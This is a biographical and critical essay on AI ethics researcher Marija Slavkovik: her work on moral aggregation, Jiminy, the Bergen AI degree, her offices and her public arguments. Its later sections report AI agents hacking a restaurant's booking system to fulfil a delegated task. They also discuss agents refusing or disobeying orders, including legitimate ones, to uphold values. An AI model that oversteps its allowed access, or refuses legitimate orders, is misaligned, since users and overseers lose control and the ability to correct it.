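Slavkovik returned to the problem in more general terms with Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025). They distinguish between two tasks that researchers often confuse. Moral aggregation weighs different moral considerations, such as privacy and truth, to judge an act. Social aggregation combines different people's views into one collective view. Machine ethics usually involves moral aggregation. Value alignment, which aims to make an AI system's behaviour fit human values, tends to rely on social aggregation, for example by training a model on many people's preferences.

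They divide a machine's moral decision into three stages. Their example is a program that must decide whether to censor a post containing "Napalm Girl", the well-known photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War.

**Evaluation** identifies the morally relevant factors and how they bear on each option:

| | Naked child | Public domain | Historical document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censor | favourable | neutral | unfavourable |
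| Leave up | unfavourable | favourable | favourable |

If the program counts favourable entries, censoring the post scores 1 and leaving it up scores 2. It could instead judge each option by its most decisive factor. If that factor is the loss of a historical document for censoring, and the exposure of a naked child for leaving the post up, the program rates both options unfavourable.

**Assessment** determines which options are permissible. If an option needs at least two favourable factors, only leaving the post up is permissible. If a single unfavourable factor rules an option out, neither option is permissible.

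**Decision** selects one of the permissible options and may take into account practical matters such as efficiency. If no option is permissible, the program needs a fallback, such as choosing the least objectionable option or asking a person.

Uncertainty complicates every stage. The program may not know who will see the post, and its designers may not know which moral theory is right. Baum and Slavkovik describe one way to handle both, which is to calculate an expected moral value for each option *a*:

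u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) · v(a, c)

Here *c* is a possible context, *v* is a way of valuing options, such as a moral theory, and Pr(c, v) is the probability assigned to that pair. The formula gives more weight to theories that seem more likely to be right, but somebody still has to decide how likely each one is.

Moral aggregation is contentious, but Baum and Slavkovik argue that asking people what they want instead still requires moral choices, a point they take from an earlier paper by Seth Baum. Someone must decide who counts as a stakeholder, how to represent and weigh their views, and which procedure to use. Sometimes the right choice may be not to aggregate at all. If a phone's owner objects to nudity and wants the phone to block it, a standard averaged over millions of other users would override a decision that arguably belongs to the owner.

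They are right that no procedure is neutral. Slavkovik's thesis had already shown that several reasonable rules can produce different results from the same votes, so whoever picks the rule influences the outcome. Training a machine on examples does not avoid the problem. Charisi and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that choosing which features of the data a system should use is, to some extent, choosing a moral theory.

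Moving the choice may still achieve something, however. People who disagree about a photograph may agree on a fair way to decide, just as voters can accept the result of an election their side lost. Baum and Slavkovik accept that social aggregation can help, but they do not examine how much disagreement it removes and how much it creates, which would require evidence about real groups. They also claim that aggregation often hides the moral choice, but this depends on the method. Anyone can inspect a published voting rule, while the preferences a model learned in training are much harder to trace.

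The same argument applies to Jiminy, which Baum and Slavkovik themselves list among the social approaches. Its designers choose the stakeholders, the shared list of conflicts and the definition of an acceptable set. The priorities matter most. If the user outranked the law when the speaker found a threat, the same six norms would lead the speaker to protect privacy instead of reporting the threat. Liao and colleagues assume the priorities are given, much as the Liverpool team assumed a ranked policy. Jiminy's priorities are at least written down, apply only in stated circumstances and are used only after the other steps have failed. People can therefore see the moral choice and dispute it, although the design does not specify who should make it.

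### What machine ethics and value alignment lack

Slavkovik also compared machine ethics with AI alignment in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a 2025 position paper written with Ajay Vishwanath, a researcher at the universities of Agder and Bergen. They conclude that neither field is closer than the other to securing ethical behaviour from AI agents.

Machine ethics draws on moral philosophy, but philosophers do not agree on a theory, and programs rarely capture the whole of the theory they are meant to follow. Some of the better-grounded experiments cover only toy problems. Vishwanath and Slavkovik think value alignment may offer a remedy because it relies on democratic procedures and on principles that people with different beliefs can all accept.

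Value alignment, by contrast, can draw on the views of many people, but the result depends on whom the developers include. Values also change, so developers must decide when to retrain a model and on whose authority. Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest supplementing human consensus with moral norms written in logic, or with agents that work out ethical principles from their surroundings. They also want ethicists and computer scientists to work together more closely. One of their examples is Delphi, a model that predicts people's moral judgments. Its developers cited the philosopher John Rawls, but critics objected that they had left out what he meant by justice.

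They also suggest, less convincingly, that current AI is utilitarian by design because training maximizes a score. Utilitarianism requires maximizing well-being, but training can reward almost anything, including obedience to a rule. They acknowledge that developers can build in norms and constraints.

Their proposals are also general, and they do not test a system that combines the two fields. Jiminy is a partial example of such a system, since it takes its norms from stakeholders, as in value alignment, and reasons explicitly with those norms, as in machine ethics. A trial with real stakeholders could show whether the combination works in practice.

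## Bergen: teaching, offices and public positions

Slavkovik has worked at the University of Bergen's Department of Information Science and Media Studies (Infomedia) since 2013. The department is part of the Faculty of Social Sciences and teaches subjects ranging from machine learning to investigative journalism. She has led the department, taught AI and its ethics there, and become a regular commentator on AI in Norway.

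### From postdoctoral fellow to head of department

She arrived as a postdoctoral fellow in June 2013. A profile listed under April 2017 in the University of Bergen's *News archive for Department of Information Science and Media Studies* still gives her this title. By late 2018 the university listed her as an associate professor on a page announcing a European conference on multi-agent systems that she would host that December. She became a full professor between May 2019, when an interviewer introduced her as an associate professor, and 2022, when the Future Week programme listed her as professor and head of department.

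Bjørnar Tessem succeeded Slavkovik as head of the department, Infomedia, on 1 August 2025, after her four-year term, according to the University of Bergen's *New leadership at the department* (2025), so her term must have begun in 2021. Infomedia is the largest department in its faculty, with up to 100 employees and more than a thousand students. University pages from her term still list her as its head, but an article she co-wrote in September 2026 lists her only as professor.

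### The AI bachelor's programme

In 2021 Infomedia opened a bachelor's programme in artificial intelligence. According to a 2023 speaker biography from EUNIS, a European organisation for university information systems, Slavkovik "championed" it. Speakers often supply such biographies themselves, and the programme was a joint effort. A university working group began looking into shared computing degrees in May 2018, and a subgroup outlined the AI degree that December. Infomedia then developed it with the Department of Informatics.

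The University of Bergen's *Opprettelse av Bachelorprogram i kunstig intelligens*, a paper for the faculty board's meeting in June 2020, explains the plan. Employers wanted AI specialists, and no bachelor's programme in Norway was devoted entirely to AI. The degree would have 180 credits:

| Part of the degree | Credits |
|---|---|
| Four new AI courses | 40 |
| Computer science | 30 |
| Mathematics and statistics | 20 |
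| Existing information science courses | 20 |
| Optional specialist courses | 30 |
| Introductory philosophy | 10 |
| Exchange semester | 30 |

The department asked for five new posts, four of them permanent academic ones. The faculty's leaders supported the programme but wanted clearer agreements on how the departments would share the work. They also made their support conditional on funding for new student places.

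The plan was to admit 30 students a year, for a total of 90. By 2023 the programme had 98 students, according to the University of Bergen's *Leading the Way in Artificial Intelligence Education*. In it, the head of studies calls the programme the first and so far only one in Norway dedicated exclusively to AI. The claim to be first comes from the department, but the 2020 board paper makes it plausible.

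### Courses and doctoral students

Slavkovik taught machine ethics before the new degree existed. The University of Bergen lists her course on the subject in spring 2017 and courses on AI ethics in 2020 and 2021. She also taught data management, machine learning, basic AI algorithms, and knowledge representation (how to store facts so that a program can reason with them). In autumn 2021, when the first AI students arrived, she taught their introduction to the field.

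The last entry on this list is Introduction to AI Ethics, a graduate course from spring 2022. The University of Bergen's *AI Education at Infomedia* reports that the course drew participants from all over Europe and that a course on research topics in AI ethics is now a regular master's course.

Her university profile lists two doctoral students as current, although they started in 2018 and 2019. Than Htut Soe studied how people and AI methods can work together in video editing, in a project with a grant of 8.4 million kroner. In 2020 he also published a paper, *Circumvention by design*, on "dark patterns" in the cookie notices of online news outlets. These designs steer users towards choices they might not otherwise make, for instance by making tracking easier to accept than to refuse. Mina Young Pedersen's thesis topic was logic and social networks.

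Another student, Hanna Kubacka, whom Slavkovik supervised jointly with Jan-Joachim Rückmann, worked on a problem closer to Slavkovik's own doctorate. Kubacka used machine learning to predict election winners under three voting rules. Under two of them, the Kemeny and Dodgson rules, the exact winner is hard to compute when there are many candidates, so a quick and usually correct prediction could be useful.

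### Offices

Her main position outside Bergen is on the board of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), where she has served since at least 2020. EurAI's *Board Composition* lists her as vice-president under Holger Hoos, whose predecessor as president left in 2024. The biography for her 2026 talk at the Greek AI conference SETN, *Good machines must be able to say no*, still lists her as vice-president. Board members serve two-year terms and can be re-elected twice. If she first joined with the board elected in September 2020, her last possible term ends in 2026.

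Slavkovik is one of four editors of the AI and society track of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), according to the journal's *Track Editors* page. The track publishes research and short opinion pieces, including pairs that take opposite sides of an argument. Contributors must support their opinions with facts or principled arguments, and all articles are peer reviewed.

| Organisation | Office | Dates |
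|---|---|---|
| EurAI | Board member | From 2020 or earlier |
| EurAI | Communications officer | In 2023 |
| EurAI | Vice-president | From 2024 or later; still listed in 2026 |
| JAIR | Editor, AI and society track | Start unclear; still listed in 2026 |
| Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Society | Vice-chair | In 2022 and 2023 |
| NORA, the Norwegian AI research consortium | Education committee | In 2022 |
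| UiB AI, which coordinates AI work at the university | Steering group | In 2024 |
| IJCAI, an international AI conference | Ethics chair | 2024 |

The Norwegian positions may have ended, since the 2026 biography does not mention them. On the NORA committee, she helped develop a national doctoral course on AI ethics. She represented the social sciences in the UiB AI steering group, according to the University of Bergen's *UiB AI årsrapport 2024*.

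IJCAI 2024, held in Jeju, South Korea, received more than 5,600 papers and accepted about one in seven. As ethics chair, Slavkovik stepped in only when a reviewer raised an ethical concern, and decided with the conference chair how to proceed. In the University of Bergen's *Can Extra Chairs Make Research More Ethical and Inclusive?* (2024), she doubts that one person should make such decisions, because much AI research has both harmful and beneficial uses and what counts as unethical depends partly on a person's culture and biases. She calls for a discussion of whether ethics chairs are effective. She also points to the written codes of journals and some large conferences, which require authors to disclose the known or expected effects of their work.

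Her doubts match her research on moral disagreement. A written code makes decisions more consistent, but someone still has to judge whether a paper breaks it. The system also depends on reviewers, because the ethics chair never sees the problems they miss.

### Living standards and broken rules

Slavkovik has publicly argued for automation since she was a postdoctoral fellow. In the profile from that time, she told the University of Bergen that the more people can automate, the higher the standard of living will be. She pointed to workers in Asia who do monotonous tasks for very low pay, and asked whether people could earn more, be happier at work and get more done if machines did these tasks. Machines may well get more done, but pay would not necessarily rise. Employers could keep the savings from replacing workers, so the result depends on how a society shares them.

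By 2019 she was paying more attention to what a machine leaves out when it takes over a person's work. In TekLab's *People know when to break the rules, but machines don't* (2019), she explains that dangerous machines used to be kept apart from the public. Industrial robots strong enough to crush a skull worked in areas that only trained staff could enter. Household robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner moved among people but were too weak to do much damage. Now people want powerful machines around them, so society must either train everybody or limit the machines.

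But limits written as rules do not replace human judgement, because people also know when to bend a rule. An interviewer may decide, against company policy, to tell a job applicant the real reason for a rejection. Slavkovik therefore recommends a kind of environmental assessment whenever a machine takes over a human activity, to find out everything the person was doing. She mentions Amazon's attempt to have an AI system assess job applications, which ended up recommending only men. This example is mainly about data, since the system learned from past decisions, but it also shows how part of a job can get lost, because the system could only repeat old patterns and could not adopt new values as a human recruiter can.

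When the interviewer asked who should decide what is right for a machine, Slavkovik answered that everyone affected by its decisions should have a say. This group is larger than the one in the Jiminy example, where the norms come from the law, the maker and the user. She also wanted developers to consider how people might abuse a product. For instance, children may make a game of a self-driving car that slows down whenever it detects them. In her view, since people get "free" services in exchange for personal data, they should be able to choose which data they hand over.

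She was cautious about machine autonomy. She said researchers were studying when a robot should refuse an order and how to design an off switch, but did not yet know how to build a machine that decides for itself. A program with ethical rules for one setting might do harm in another.

After Slavkovik presented Jiminy at a conference in Hawaii in January 2019, *New Scientist* wrote about it. The *Daily Mail* followed with an article headlined "Alexa, call the police!", which other outlets repeated. Slavkovik found the *Daily Mail* article "remarkably un-clickbaity", but objected that it concentrated on the marijuana example and gave the impression that the team had built a working system. She and her colleagues were not saying that smart assistants should report their owners. The example came from Louise Dennis, who had asked teenagers whether the assistant should call the police.

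Slavkovik suspected that such misunderstandings arise partly because people do not appreciate foundational research. She wrote about this in *The usefulness of useless AI*, an opinion article published on AIhub in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic. In every crisis, she writes, somebody asks where the robots are to save us, and universities seem to offer only grant applications for theoretical problems. Yet automation is now so common in daily life that people often do not notice it.

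### The cost of not automating

While she was head of department, apparently in autumn 2024, Slavkovik gave another interview. In the University of Bergen's *Professor Slavkovik*, she argues that refusing to automate also has drawbacks. Europe's population is shrinking, but people want to keep their standard of living, work reasonable hours and have time for their own interests. Without more automation, she says, public services will get worse because there will not be enough people to run them. She expects jobs to change rather than disappear. She also says that technology has usually improved society and that most people did not live better in the past.

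This argument is stronger than the one in her earlier profile because it starts from a shortage of workers, not from the assumption that employers will share their savings. But history is less helpful on the question of who loses during the change. Slavkovik accepts this, and says that society must not automate without considering the short-term harm to individuals and to society.

Her main concern is algorithmic decision-making in public bodies, where officials use computer analysis to make or support decisions about citizens. According to Slavkovik, governments use it for tasks such as checking migrants' identities and assessing help with electricity bills. She thinks public services need more of it, but also sees a particular danger. A customer who dislikes a shop's predictions about shoplifting can go to another shop, but someone has no alternative to Nav, Norway's welfare and employment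 agency, if it predicts that they will be unemployed for a long time.

She therefore wants citizens to trust these systems to the right degree, and to have the knowledge and means to challenge a decision. At the time of the interview, she was in the last round for a large European research grant to study this. Two papers she co-wrote in 2025 deal with how individuals can find out whether a system is treating them fairly and how they can contest decisions made by opaque AI.

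Ideally, she says, a public servant would look at the system's assessment and approve it. This takes staff time, which she expects to run short. An official with hundreds of cases a day may end up approving whatever the computer recommends, and citizens would then depend even more on being able to object.

She makes a similar argument about universities in an undated opinion piece for På Høyden, a University of Bergen news site. She warns that they may put so much energy into detecting and preventing cheating with AI that they lose sight of their purpose.

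### Machines that can refuse

In her 2026 SETN talk, Slavkovik argued that good machines must be able to break rules. In 2019 she had described rule-breaking as something people do and machines cannot.

She starts by distinguishing instruction from delegation. A conventional program is a very detailed, unambiguous instruction. Delegating a task means saying what you want and leaving the method to someone else, and AI agents increasingly let people do this in ordinary language. But an agent that chooses its own method must also avoid unacceptable ones. If you ask your partner to book a table for dinner, you don't expect them to hack the restaurant's booking system, but Slavkovik notes that AI agents have done this.

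She also concludes that agents sometimes need to disobey an order or break a rule to uphold the values behind it, which she admits may seem counterintuitive. The Liverpool aircraft already had a limited form of this ability, since it could break the Rules of the Air when every alternative was worse. Her talk concerns a wider class of systems, groups of agents that follow shared norms, and covers robots that refuse orders and agents that break rules to benefit others.

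It is difficult to allow the good kind of disobedience without the bad. The agent that hacks a booking system also breaks a rule for a goal its user considers good. To tell the cases apart, an agent needs a ranking of values and rules, which again raises the question of who should write it. An agent that can refuse a harmful order can also refuse a legitimate one by mistake, which makes it harder for people to correct. Stopping to ask a person would avoid some of these mistakes but make the agent less useful for delegation.

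### A boundary nobody can see

In September 2026 Slavkovik and Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University with a part-time professorship in Bergen, addressed business leaders in Digi.no's *Det vanligste KI-spørsmålet er et risikospørsmål* ("The most common AI question is a risk question"). The question is how a company can get value out of AI, and they argue that both adopting it and holding back carry risks. Some companies have already laid off staff too quickly, then quietly rehired people at great expense when the technology disappointed them.

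Slavkovik and Mattei suggest setting aside the word "intelligence" and treating AI as a new wave of automation. Society has been through such waves before, including one in the 1960s. Factory managers could put a fence around a robot arm and see where responsibility passed from person to machine. Language models help to make decisions and process documents in the background, often without users noticing, so they can't be fenced off in the same way. Slavkovik and Mattei argue that the risk lies in this invisible boundary between human judgement and automated systems. The comparison extends what Slavkovik said in 2019 about robots in closed areas, replacing household machines with office software.

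They recommend that companies work more closely with researchers. Consultants can tell a company what its competitors are doing today, while researchers can explain why the technology is developing as it is and where it is heading. Many North American academics divide their time between universities and the big AI laboratories. Norway has no such laboratories, but its companies could still use academic advice. As professors, the two have an interest in recommending academics. They also concede that research moves slowly, since twenty years is a short time in research but even one year is long in business. A company that has to decide this quarter may therefore still need consultants.

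The article is about risks to organisations. Neither it nor the 2019 and 2024 interviews cover specific AI laws or the possibility of a global catastrophe caused by AI.

The agents that hacked a booking system complicate the comparison with earlier automation. Engineers specify a factory robot's movements, so they know in advance what to fence off. These agents found a method that their users had not asked for, and many people would call that intelligence. Slavkovik and Mattei could reply that the label "intelligence" makes little difference to a manager. Someone delegated a task, the software took a step that nobody saw, and a person still has to answer for it, which is the kind of hidden handover they warn about. This is a convincing account of responsibility, but it is less helpful for prevention, because a company that plans for AI as it once planned for robot arms will look for failures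 in the steps it assigned to the machine and may overlook steps the machine could add.
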